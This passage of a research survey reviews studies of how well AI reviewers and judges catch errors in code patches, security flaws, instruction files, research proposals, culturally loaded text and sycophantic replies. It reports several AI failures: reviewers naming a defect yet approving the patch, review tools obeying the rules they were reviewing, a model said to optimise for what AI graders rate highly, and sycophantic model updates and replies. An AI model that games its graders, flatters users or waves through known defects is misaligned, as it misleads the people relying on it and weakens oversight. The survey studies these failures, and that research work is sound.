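| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
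| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

(The table counts 15 replies without a usable verdict as rejections.)

Even at high effort, the reviewers accepted 45% to 51% of the wrong patches. They rejected few correct ones, but 35 correct patches is too small a sample to estimate a low false-alarm rate precisely. Two false alarms in 35 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19% (at 95% confidence).

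More effort helped every model, though the gains came at different effort levels. Opus caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low, at an extra cost of $0.41 per catch. At high effort it caught one more than at medium, for an extra $2.30. Sonnet and Haiku caught six and seven more, respectively, at high effort than at medium. Only the Opus analysis was preregistered, and Sonnet's overall improvement narrowly missed statistical significance.

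Opus answered without any reasoning in 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews and approved all 18 patches, six of which were wrong.

Haiku at high effort rejected 27 wrong patches, nearly as many as the 29 Opus rejected at medium effort, and cost about a twelfth as much. The study is too small to show whether the two are equally good. Differences between patches explained about 56% of the variation in catches, while the choice of model and effort explained only about 5%, so the same patches tended to be hard to catch regardless of model or effort.

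According to Shen and colleagues, about a sixth of the Django patches that pass the original tests fail the stronger ones. At that rate, 83% of patches accepted without a reviewer would be correct, compared with 91% of those Opus accepts at high effort. About a third of the patches Opus rejects would also be correct.

### Describing a defect and passing the patch

The reviewers often described the defect that made a patch wrong and then approved the patch anyway. Two of the Claude models later read the reviews and classified what each reviewer had found. In the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewers named the tested defect in 111 and described part of it in another 64. Haiku at high effort accepted 28 wrong patches and had named the defect in 16 of them. No person checked these classifications.

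The reviewers named the tested defect in 146 of their 205 rejections of wrong patches. They also named it in some wrong patches that they approved. At high effort, the three models named the defect in 60% to 65% of wrong patches, but they rejected only 31% to 40% of wrong patches for that reason.

The same sums suggest that more effort helps partly because the reviewer finds more defects. Opus named the defect in 23 wrong patches at low effort and 36 at high effort. It still approved 11 of those patches at low effort and 14 at high effort. However, longer reviews mention more things, and Shen and colleagues think effort may also change whether a reviewer decides that a defect matters.

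Similarly, Ghafouri's clinical judges noted a misreported figure but still rated the run safe, even though the record showed that the figure was wrong. This kind of lapse is more understandable in code review, where the bug description may not specify whether the behaviour is a defect.

### Does the issue require what the test checks?

The reviewers' approval may have been defensible for most of the wrong patches. After the Opus runs, Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 judge whether each issue (the bug report or request behind the patch) requires the behaviour that the failing test checks. The result was yes for 6 of the 55 patches and no for 32.

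| Does the issue require the tested behaviour? | Wrong patches | Opus accepted | Sonnet accepted | Haiku accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unclear | 14 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| No | 32 | 17 | 18 | 17 |
| No failing test (found wrong by reading) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All the acceptances in this table are at high effort.

The password patches show how such a dispute can arise. Yu and colleagues summarise the issue as a request to pass the password through an environment variable, with no mention of passwords that aren't text. A maintainer might well want numeric passwords to work, and the official fix converts them to text so that they do, but a reviewer who approves a patch without that conversion hasn't clearly overlooked a requirement.

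Excluding the 32 disputed patches, the models at high effort accepted 8, 9 and 11 of the remaining 23 (35% to 48%), so the disputed cases explain some of the leniency but not most of it. On those 23 patches alone, no model showed a statistically clear benefit from extra effort. The reviewers' results look much better on the six patches with a clear requirement, but six is too few to estimate recall.

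The split depends on a single judge, Opus, which was also one of the reviewers. If Opus tends to read issues narrowly, it would approve a patch as a reviewer and then, as the judge, excuse that approval when asked about the requirement. People would have to repeat the classification to check whether this happened.

Shen and colleagues had already revised the labels once, after collecting the reviews, by rechecking all 90 patches against written rules. They changed eight from wrong to correct because the failing test was broken or checked an arbitrary detail, such as the wording of a message. They changed three from correct to wrong because they found inputs that the official fix handles and the patch doesn't. Under the original labels, the models accepted 55% to 58% of the wrong patches at high effort.

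Some false alarms are just as debatable. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 pointed to a real defect that the official fix shares. These 18 count as false alarms only because the official fix is the standard for correctness.

Opus may also have compared patches with a fix it remembered. Given only the text of the issues, it reproduced 67% of the lines in the official fixes that didn't appear in that text. Remembering the fix didn't seem to help it review, since at high effort it accepted 57% of the wrong patches where it could recall the whole fix and 31% where it could recall only part. It may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, but the issues it remembers best may also be harder to review.

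### Logic errors and memory errors

It is harder to dispute that a security flaw is an error, because the project later had to repair it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, collected 265 cases from nine projects written in C, C++ or Rust, including Firefox and OpenSSL. In nearly every case, the AI reviewers received the original change that introduced the vulnerability, along with the rest of the code. The researchers confirmed most of the flaws by running the same triggering input on the code before the change, after it, and after the repair.

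Eight models reviewed the changes. A judge built on Claude Opus 5.5 gave credit only if a report explained the real cause of the flaw. Recall ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6, and it varied by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Cases | Average recall | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety, such as reading past the end of a buffer | 125 | 73.1% | 40.0% | 85.6% |
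| Integer overflow, where a number exceeds its storage | 44 | 62.8% | 45.5% | 84.1% |
| Logic error | 86 | 51.5% | 18.6% | 69.8% |
| Concurrency, where parallel operations interfere | 10 | 43.8% | 0% | 60.0% |

Part of the gap between logic errors and memory-safety flaws comes from the mix of projects. About a third of the logic errors are in V8, Google's JavaScript engine, where the models found 45% of flaws on average, the lowest figure for any project. Outside V8, every reviewer still found a smaller share of logic errors than of memory-safety flaws, by 4 to 22 percentage points, but several of those differences could be due to chance.

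The rest of the gap may reflect how much a reviewer has to know about the particular program. Reading past the end of a buffer is wrong in any program, so a model can recognise it from thousands of other examples. A logic error breaks a rule specific to one program, which the reviewer must first work out from the surrounding code. No experiment has isolated this explanation, but Yang and colleagues found that recall fell from 70% when the cause of a flaw lay in one file to 39% when it involved five or more, which fits the idea that it is hard to piece together code spread across files.

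The gap also seems to be shrinking. Recall on logic errors was 27 points lower than on memory flaws for GPT-5.6 sol, and 15 points lower for the newer GPT-6 sol.

In 68% of the misses, the reviewer reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong cause. For example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left a pointer to memory that the program would later release. All eight models commented on the right file. Four reported that the memory would never be released, which is nearly the opposite problem, and the three GPT models classified the flaw as a logic bug.

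A benchmark that gave credit for finding the right location would hide these mistakes. After the researchers repaired the flaws, about 75% of reviews still reported a problem in one of the same files, compared with the 63% of reviews of the faulty versions that correctly explained the flaw. Some reports on the repaired code may describe other real problems, so the 75% is not a false-alarm rate.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, found a quite different pattern in Python projects. They traced 174 bugs from SWE-bench Verified to the changes that introduced them, and had GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini review those changes. GPT-5.2 found 27% of the bugs in one reading, and 33% when it went back to look for bugs it had missed. Going back also produced more useless comments, and the number of useful comments for each useless one fell from about five to two.

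The reviewers did well on structural bugs, which are errors in code organization or logic flow, and on faults where components meet. They found none of the memory bugs. They caught a larger share of severe bugs than of minor or moderate ones, and a larger share of bugs that affect speed or reliability than of those that affect usability or whether a feature works correctly. Pereira and colleagues suggest that slow loops and missing error handling are visible in the code, while spotting usability and functional faults often requires knowledge from outside the change.

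These results may be consistent with the security study's high recall on memory flaws. About 80% of the CR-Bench bugs are structural, which leaves roughly 35 for the other seven categories. Python also manages memory automatically, so its few memory bugs are probably not the buffer errors common in C. Pereira and colleagues add that memory bugs usually show up when a program runs, and their reviewers saw only the change and its description. A language model assigned the categories and severities, which is another reason to be cautious about the results for the smaller groups.

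### Rejecting code that meets the requirement

Reviewers can also mistake correct code for buggy code, especially when the prompt encourages them to find fault. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on short Python functions, each in a correct and a buggy version. The models had to compare each function with a written description and couldn't run the code.

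On the largest set of functions, GPT-4o rejected 36% of the correct versions when it had to answer only yes or no. This rose to 74% when it also had to explain its answer, and to 88% when it had to propose a fix as well. With the yes-or-no prompt, it accepted under 4% of the buggy versions, so the longer prompts could prevent few wrong approvals. Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected between 56% and 62% of the correct versions with all three prompts.

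Nearly half of the explanations for these wrong rejections cited supposed logic errors, often without an input that would demonstrate them. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description.

The Claude 5.5 reviewers raised far fewer false alarms. They are newer models, could run the code, and had instructions to reject only for defects that matter. They also backed up 216 of their 232 rejections with a demonstration, such as an input and the wrong output it produced. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these things helped most.

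When the older models correctly rejected a buggy function, they were good at describing what would go wrong but worse at explaining why. Their explanations matched the recorded bug type in 81% of cases where logic was missing, but 55% named a different type where the function contained excess logic.

These figures cover only bugs that the models had already rejected, so they don't measure how often a model notices missing logic and may be consistent with verifiers' tendency to overlook omissions. The descriptions also stated what each short function should do, which makes a missing step easier to identify than a missing fact in a long medical note. The models may also label too many bugs as missing logic, which would raise their scores on that category and lower them on all others. In one example, a loop for counting digits stopped at the wrong number, and the reviewer complained that the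 counting logic was missing.

The study also tested whether running the reviewer's proposed fix could correct wrong rejections. A program runs the original function and the fix on the benchmark's tests and some newly generated ones. If the original passes and the fix changes nothing or breaks something, the program overturns the rejection. On the largest set, this reduced the average false-alarm rate from 69% to 29% and only slightly increased the number of buggy functions that got through.

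The method would be riskier for patches like those in the Django study. When a wrong patch already passes the existing tests, only the newly generated tests could stop the program from overturning a correct rejection.

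## Can a verifier tell that the work served the wrong goal?

A patch can match the bug report exactly, pass every test and still be something the project's maintainers don't want. A verifier that compares such a patch with the report finds nothing wrong, because it doesn't have the requester's purpose, which the report may not include.

Suppose two landlords type the same request for a rent letter, and the assistant drafts the same letter for both, including a stern paragraph about eviction. The first landlord wants to keep the tenant and the second would be glad to see the tenant leave, so the letter serves the wrong goal only for the first. A verifier that sees only the request and the letter receives the same input in both cases, so its paired discrimination is zero.

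A verifier that isn't given the landlord's goal can still guess it well. If 90 of every 100 landlords want to keep a tenant who pays on time, a verifier that flags every paragraph that works against keeping the tenant is right 90% of the time. But its recall and false-alarm rate are both 100%, because it relies on what landlords usually want and can't distinguish the 10 who want something else.

This also explains why it is hard to test verifiers on wrong-goal errors. Researchers plant most errors by editing the output. To plant a wrong goal, they would have to leave the output unchanged and change what the person wanted, then decide how much evidence of that change to show the verifier, perhaps in an earlier email. Researchers have used substitutes, such as maintainers' decisions about code, human reviewers' objections and experts' preferences between research proposals. All of these mix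 wrong goals with other errors.

### Patches that maintainers would turn down

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR examined whether maintainers would accept AI patches that pass the SWE-bench Verified tests. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI patches without being told who or what had written them. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

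The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged into their code, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Only some of these rejections point to a wrong goal. The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't properly fix the problem, because it broke other code, or because the code was of poor quality, for example verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. The first two reasons mostly involve reasoning errors and omissions, which stronger tests could catch, and The Decoder notes that many rejections were for functional faults. Poor quality is closer to a wrong goal, because someone who asks for a bug fix usually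 also wants code that others can maintain, and tests of the program's behaviour don't check for that.

The rejected human patches show that the maintainers' standard wasn't very stable either. Some of the disagreement was over finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable. When METR applied that looser criterion to the AI patches, the models still scored only about half as well as on the tests.

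In METR's study, passing the tests was weak evidence that a maintainer would want the patch. METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems.

### Rules that shouldn't be there

Reviews of instruction files come closer to testing for wrong goals. Instruction files are text files, such as AGENTS.md, that tell coding agents how to work in a project, including which commands to run and which files to leave alone. A rule in such a file can be true, clear and neatly formatted, and the project may still be better off without it. No compiler or test detects that, so whoever reviews the change has to catch it.

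Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that touched instruction files. In about 72% of them, nobody commented on the substance of the instruction file. The researchers sorted the comments reviewers did make into 16 kinds of concern, four of which are about whether the content belongs in the file at all. For example, one reviewer of the Java framework Quarkus asked whether the project wanted AI agents to use a particular feature.

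AI reviewers on GitHub almost never raised such concerns. Human reviewers questioned whether a rule or file should exist in 3.9% of their comments and called something trivial in 5.6%, compared with 0.2% and 0.4% for AI reviewers. Perhaps nobody had set up those AI reviewers to look for such things, so the researchers ran three AI review tools on 446 of the pull requests, gave them the full repository, and counted how many of the 1,912 concerns raised by humans the tools also raised. The tools were Codex running on GPT-5.5, OpenCode on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

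| Human reviewer's concern | Number | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule or file shouldn't exist | 98 | 5 (5.1%) | 5 (5.1%) | 1 (1.0%) |
| It is trivial | 146 | 0 | 1 (0.7%) | 0 |
| It is in the wrong place | 94 | 3 (3.2%) | 0 | 0 |
| It addresses the wrong reader | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A stated fact is wrong | 199 | 8 (4.0%) | 10 (5.0%) | 6 (3.0%) |
| It is out of date | 69 | 5 (7.2%) | 4 (5.8%) | 4 (5.8%) |
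| A command or link doesn't work | 134 | 6 (4.5%) | 9 (6.7%) | 9 (6.7%) |
| It refers to something that never existed | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Formatting or spelling | 76 | 2 (2.6%) | 0 | 0 |
| Something is missing | 648 | 27 (4.2%) | 22 (3.4%) | 5 (0.8%) |
| All concerns, including six kinds not listed | 1,912 | 75 (3.9%) | 62 (3.2%) | 25 (1.3%) |

Yang, He and Zhou conclude that AI reviewers sometimes raise concerns they can check against an outside fact, but almost never notice when an instruction shouldn't exist. The table gives this some support. The tools raised 0.3% to 2.2% of the concerns in the first four rows combined, and 4.7% to 5.7% of those about wrong facts, outdated content and broken commands or links.

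Some rows fit the conclusion less well. OpenCode and Claude Code each raised 5.1% of the objections to a rule's existence, slightly more than their shares of the objections about wrong facts. The tools raised none of the 38 concerns about files, commands or practices that had never existed in the project, although a search of the repository would probably have exposed many of these errors.

The formatting row suggests that the test measures something besides the ability to spot faults. AI reviewers can evidently spot formatting faults, since formatting was the most common subject of AI comments on GitHub, at 19%. Yet no tool raised more than 2 of the 76 formatting faults that humans had pointed out.

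Several features of the test lowered every figure. A tool got credit only if a passage in its review raised the same concern as a human, in the same direction, though the wording could differ. It got no credit for a valid concern that no human had raised. About a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters and didn't engage with the instructions. In the full collection, 69% of the pull requests also changed other files, most often code, so the tools may have commented on those instead. The tools also load a project's instruction files as their own instructions, and in several cases they obeyed the rules they were reviewing.

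A human baseline would help too. One person's comments don't cover all of a file's faults, and a second person would have made only some of the same comments. Without knowing how many, we can't say exactly how bad 4% is. It is probably still bad, because Yang, He and Zhou cite a benchmark of ordinary code review in which single tools reached a recall of 20% to 32%. Where the outcome was known, people who submitted the changes also acted on 71% of the concerns that all three tools had missed, so most of those concerns were worth raising. That share is somewhat inflated, because the researchers had used such action as one sign that a concern was valid.

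With these caveats, the study shows that general review tools seldom question whether a rule is worth having when left to choose what to comment on. The result is clearest for trivial rules, where the three tools together had one match in 438 chances. The tools might do much better if asked whether the project needed a specific rule, but the study didn't test this.

An automated reviewer's suggestions can serve a different goal from the author's. In one case, Codex reviewed a change to NVIDIA's NeMo Curator and recommended keeping support for Python 3.10 and adding the GPU installation source. Both suggestions would be sensible for a project with other plans, but the change's author had decided to focus on Python 3.12 and ignore GPUs for now.

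### Which research is worth doing?

A more direct test is to show a judge two pieces of work and ask which is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this with proposals for AI safety research. A proposal can be clear and feasible and answer the question it was written for, but not be worth several months of somebody's time.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and reported strong confidence about. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

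To estimate how well a human would do, Baig and colleagues used the scores of researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion. These researchers' preferences matched the benchmark 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the results of the other 18 models were compatible with guessing, which would score 50%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which had no discussion. Before their own discussions, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. When a reader raised this in the LessWrong comments on *TASTE*, one of the researchers replied that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

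Fable 5 was less accurate when both proposals answered the same question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Since its overall accuracy was 60%, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. Guessing would get about half of those right, so Fable 5 seems to have applied a different standard from the researchers'.

That standard was probably how well a proposal answered its question, according to Baig and colleagues. Their scoring guide told both the researchers and the models not to focus on this, but 42% of the models' explanations for same-question pairs still relied on the question, compared with 5% for the other pairs. When the researchers hid the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that a judge may reward a good match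 with the request even when told that other things matter more. Such a judge would tend to pass work that serves the wrong goal.

Being good at other tasks doesn't seem to make a model good at telling whether work served the wrong goal. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. But each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it is hard to tell which models are better.

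Choosing between proposals also depends on more than goals. In the recorded discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A model that understands what the researchers value could therefore still do badly on the benchmark because it makes poor technical predictions.

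Models seem to be better at designing research than at choosing what to study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the scholar's published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions. This test measures how well models do research, so it is only indirect evidence about how well they check it.

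An AI judge may also miss wrong goals in models that have learned to please judges. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement. If it is right, an AI judge would be a poor safeguard against this model's wrong goals, because its work would tend to look good to the judge whether or not it served the user.

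### Stating the purpose, or asking for it

A verifier that misses wrong goals because it doesn't know the work's purpose might catch more of them if told the purpose. Baig and colleagues tested a version of this by running five models with and without the scoring guide, which explains what the researchers were looking for. With the guide, Fable 5 rose from 46% to 60% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 40% to 55%, while Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 gained between 1 and 5 points. Some of these differences could be noise because there were so few pairs. Even with the guide, no model got close to 77%.

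Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences was less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 48% to 54% when it received examples as well as the guide, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest this was because the models often relied on shortcuts, such as looking for techniques a researcher seemed to like, which don't help much with a proposal on another subject.

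A written standard can also be much more specific than a general guide. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote down what they would require before merging a patch for the coding benchmark FrontierCode, including requirements beyond passing the tests. A requirement such as "don't change files unrelated to the bug" lets a verifier check the patch against part of the maintainer's purpose. A patch that fails to serve that part of the purpose then contradicts or omits something in the written standard, which verifiers have a better chance of catching.

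Each maintainer spent over 40 hours on this work, which is reasonable for a benchmark but not for an ordinary request. People also can't list everything they want in advance. The landlord may never have thought about how the tenant would react to the eviction paragraph, and so wouldn't have mentioned wanting to keep her.

A verifier could instead ask a person whether the work serves the right goal. Yang, He and Zhou suggest that an AI reviewer should fix simple faults itself but ask the maintainer about matters such as whether a rule is necessary. It would first search the project's history and past discussions so that it could ask a specific question. They haven't built such a reviewer, and nobody seems to have measured how many wrong goals it would catch by asking.

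A verifier that can question the user could in principle catch many of these errors, because the answers can show which goal the user has. But it has to recognise when to ask. Models did badly at a related task in formal mathematics, where GPT-6 Astra recognised only 28% of the ambiguous cases. The verifier also has to choose a useful question. If two landlords request the same letter but only one wants to keep the tenant, both would say yes to "Is this the letter you asked for?", but they would give different answers to "Do you mind if the tenant leaves?"

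Asking about the goal is less decisive when a project belongs to several people. The *TASTE* researchers barely agreed with one another until they talked, and some of their disagreements were about what matters in research. A verifier that asked only one of them would have only that person's goal to check against, and could reject work that a colleague wanted.

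## Do verifiers catch errors of value and cultural meaning?

An AI's work can be accurate, serve the purpose of the person who asked for it, and still misjudge what matters. For example, a rent letter that belittles the tenant's hardship gets the tone wrong and gives too little weight to a harm.

A detail can also mean something to readers that the writer didn't intend. In a story set in Indonesia, a model described the scent of jasmine as "typically a harbinger of peace". Many readers think of jasmine as just a pleasant smell, but Indonesian readers, especially Javanese ones, associate it with funerals and spirits, so the sentence makes a peaceful scene eerie for them.

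The jasmine story comes from *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether LLM judges can find the errors that native speakers notice. The researchers call an error thin if it is on the surface or easy to verify, such as a misused word or a false fact about a country, and thick if noticing it takes a feel for the culture, as in the jasmine story.

### How native speakers and models marked the errors

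Three models wrote 1,050 responses to everyday requests for stories, ideas and practical advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. They answered in English and, for every country except the United States, also in the main local language. Another model then corrected plain grammar mistakes so that they wouldn't distract from subtler errors.

Two native speakers read each response, marked the passages that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, and explained why. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same. Each native speaker then checked the passages marked by the other and by the models. The researchers kept a passage only if everyone who checked it agreed it was wrong, which left 7,470 errors. Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors the native speakers found, 39.1% of those Gemini found and 24.0% of those GPT-5.1 found.

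Ten models then looked for the errors. A model got credit if the passage it marked overlapped enough with the one in the answer key. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best F1, 0.51, with a recall of 55% and a precision of 46%. Claude Opus 4.7 had lower recall (36%) but higher precision (55%).

The table gives the range of recall among the six best judges for five of the seven kinds of cultural and linguistic error.

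| Kind of error | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit language error (thin) | Uses the Indonesian word for soybeans to mean soy milk | 36–72% |
| Cultural inaccuracy (thin) | Names a degree that the university doesn't offer | 38–69% |
| Wrong scope (thick) | Treats "religious activities" as a synonym for Islamic study | 28–47% |
| Wrong connotation (thick) | Presents the scent of jasmine as peaceful | 25–55% |
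| Missing context (thick) | Lists Indonesia's minority religions without Catholicism and Confucianism | 19–31% |

Judges did worst on missing context, which fits their trouble with omissions in medical notes. But the line between thin and thick errors is less sharp than the labels suggest. The best of the six judges at catching connotation errors found 55% of them, while the worst at catching explicit language errors found only 36%.

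Not all of these are errors of value or meaning in the sense of the rent-letter table. The missing religions are an ordinary omission, because a verifier with a list of Indonesia's recognised religions could catch them. The jasmine is closer to a value error, because catching it requires knowledge of how readers will interpret it.

In a second test, the models judged whether each sentence contained an error, which lets us estimate false alarms. The published scores imply that about 18% of the sentences were faulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 53% of the faulty sentences and about 8% of the others, GPT-5.5 flagged 39% and 4%, and Opus 4.7 flagged 24% and 2%. Opus judged about 85% of all sentences correctly, but a judge that passed every sentence would have been correct on about 82%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real errors that no annotator marked.

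Fact-checking is a poor substitute for a judge when the errors are cultural. In one test, a model extracted cultural claims from the responses and looked for support on Wikipedia or through Google, and F1 was only 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google. One response described *han* as a Korean concept of collective grief, which a search confirmed. Korean readers still objected because the response tied *han* to mourning the dead, when it is a much broader historical feeling.

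### How far to trust the labels

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 helped find the errors, which probably inflates the scores of newer Gemini and GPT models, since they may detect the same errors. On the errors that people had found, Gemini 3 Flash's recall fell from 58% to 48%, and no other judge did better.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the judges in the test, also sorted the errors into categories. On a sample of 191, it agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.56, about the same as two humans agreed with each other (0.59). This agreement is only moderate, so the recall for any one category is rough.

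Some of the labels are also debatable. The missing context category is supposed to cover only critical, non-negotiable omissions, yet one of its examples is a football fan in a Seoul sports bar who drinks soda instead of beer. The explanation calls this only "slightly out of place", so a judge that accepts the example has made a minor error at most.

### What definitions and examples recovered

Gemma 4 31B's recall as a judge rose from 34% to 39% when its prompt included definitions of the error categories, 14 marked paragraphs (two for each category) and two clean ones. Recall rose by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones. Precision fell from 60% to 52%, so F1 barely changed. These rates imply that only about a quarter of the extra flags matched a marked error.

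When the marked example paragraphs contained only thin errors, recall fell in four of the five thick categories. Two Gemini models gained more from the guidance, about 10 to 12 points of recall on thick cultural errors, but their F1 fell slightly. A prompt can tell a model to check connotation, but it can't supply cultural knowledge the model never learned.

### Ethical errors when the rule is written down

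Verifiers have much higher recall in the few tests of ethical judgement, but those tests are small, and the judge with the best result was given the relevant rule.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Support Crosses the Line*, tested models that offer mental health support in Chinese. They took 106 principles from Chinese laws and professional codes, such as not deciding for a client whether to end a relationship. For up to 15 turns, a simulated user pressed the model to break one of these principles. The judge, Qwen3-32B, received the principle, the conversation so far and the latest reply.

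Two experts labelled 100 of these conversations, agreeing on 92% before discussing the rest. We calculate from the published rates that 65 contained a violation, and that the judge caught 58 of these (89%) and flagged 6 of the other 35 (17%).

The high recall shows that a model can apply a stated principle to a conversation, but not that it would have thought of the principle by itself. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) suggests that thinking of the principle is harder. Models did clearly worse than philosophers at picking out the morally relevant features of unfamiliar stories, but reasoned well once the features were pointed out. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models overlooked moral content in texts unless prompted to find more.

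The judge also needs to see the whole conversation. By its count, GPT-5.5 broke a principle in its first reply in 7% of the scenarios and at some point in the conversation in 31%, so a verifier that read only first replies would have missed most of the scenarios with a violation.

Detecting unsafe clinical advice comes closest to testing whether verifiers catch badly weighed harms. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), physicians labelled 72 replies, many of them to prompts that forced the model to commit to an answer. The automated judge caught 7 of the 8 replies that physicians considered unsafe. It also flagged about four safe replies for each unsafe one it caught, which implies a false-alarm rate of over 40%. Because the sample included only eight unsafe replies, true recall could easily be much lower than 7 in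 8.

No one seems to have measured how often verifiers catch errors in weighing harms more generally, such as treating a serious loss as trivial. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are worse at recognising unsafe financial advice than explicit violence. But it measured the judges' consistency without human labels, and a judge can consistently miss the same error. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found that judges and clinicians also differ over what a medical answer must include.

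### Flattery

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is a value error when a reply puts winning the user's approval above telling them what they need to hear. Verifiers catch blatant cases easily. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), model judges clearly separated replies written to be sycophantic from more moderate ones.

Automated judges have mixed results on less obvious flattery. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored memories about a user, compared a judge's verdicts with human labels on 50 replies. The published rates imply that the judge caught 25 of 31 sycophantic replies (81%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 19 (26%). In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), judges without special training performed near chance on replies from open-source models, and every method did so on replies from GPT-5.6-Luna.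 Models that flattered more often were easier to catch, perhaps because their flattery followed a template.

In the largest test, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026, *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*) had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tutor simulated students who held a misconception. The students then pressed the tutor to agree, for example by claiming that their notes supported them. Kasneci and Kasneci counted a reply as sycophantic if it endorsed or substantially blurred the misconception.

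The same two models judged all 4,529 usable replies. Claude flagged 634 and GPT-5.2 flagged 120, none of which GPT-5.2 had written. Kasneci and Kasneci then read the 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and classed 520 as sycophantic. GPT-5.2 had also missed most of the sycophantic replies written by Claude, so its main problem was probably general leniency, though it may also have favoured its own replies.

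Claude looks nearly perfect by these labels because most of the replies the researchers read were ones it had flagged. They also checked a sample of 98 replies that both judges had passed and found that 10 were sycophantic. If the same share holds for all roughly 3,900 replies that both judges passed, both missed about 400 sycophantic replies. Claude's recall would then be about 60% and GPT-5.2's about 11%. Because the sample is small, Claude's recall could be between about 47% and 74%.

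Other papers report only how well automated judges agree with people. In *FIGS* (2026), a judge's sycophancy scores had a weighted kappa of 0.75 with human scores on one set of conversations and 0.63 on another. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a model's ratings of flattery correlated with human ratings at least as strongly as two people's ratings correlated with each other.

Neither result measures recall. These measures give partial credit for scores that are nearly right, so a judge that scores most replies about right can still rate many bad ones as barely acceptable. The judge in *PersistBench* had a weighted kappa of 0.73 but missed about a fifth of the sycophantic replies.

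Verifiers also miss errors that nobody has built a check for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions, then withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations had generally looked good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it liked it.

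### When competent people disagree

All of these recall figures depend on someone being able to judge which outputs are wrong. For cultural meaning, local consensus arguably settles this. Whether jasmine suggests funerals to Javanese readers is a fact about those readers, and a writer who wants a peaceful scene has failed if those readers find it eerie. A professional code plays a similar role for counsellors. On this view, a verifier that passes the jasmine sentence makes an error just as much as one that passes an incorrect sum.

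The opposing view is that a benchmark's consensus is only the opinion of its annotators. *JuICE* warns against treating its own labels as a "monolithic truth". Its annotators were recruited mainly through universities and an online platform. Eight of the ten Korean annotators were under 25, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshi annotators were men. Older Koreans or Bangladeshi women might have marked different passages.

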